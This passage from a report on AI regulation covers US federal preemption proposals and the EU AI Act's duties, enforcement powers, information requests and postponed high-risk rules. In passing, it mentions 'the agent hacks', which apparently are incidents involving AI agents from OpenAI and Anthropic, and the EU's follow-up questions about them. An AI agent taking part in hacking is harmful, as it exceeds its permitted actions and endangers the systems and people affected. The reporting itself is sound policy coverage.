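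Federal law could override such rules. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, would bar state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce his AI safety bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

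### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers, but it doesn't require general-purpose models to be approved before release. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which also calls for safety margins when judging whether a risk is acceptable.

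Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) and RANE (2026) report that it can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers let the Commission stop a model's sale, but usually only after people have begun using it.

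Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. After the agent hacks, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected Europe. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

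The Act comes closest to drug-style premarket approval in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers must show that these systems meet the rules before selling them, in many cases through their own assessments. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.
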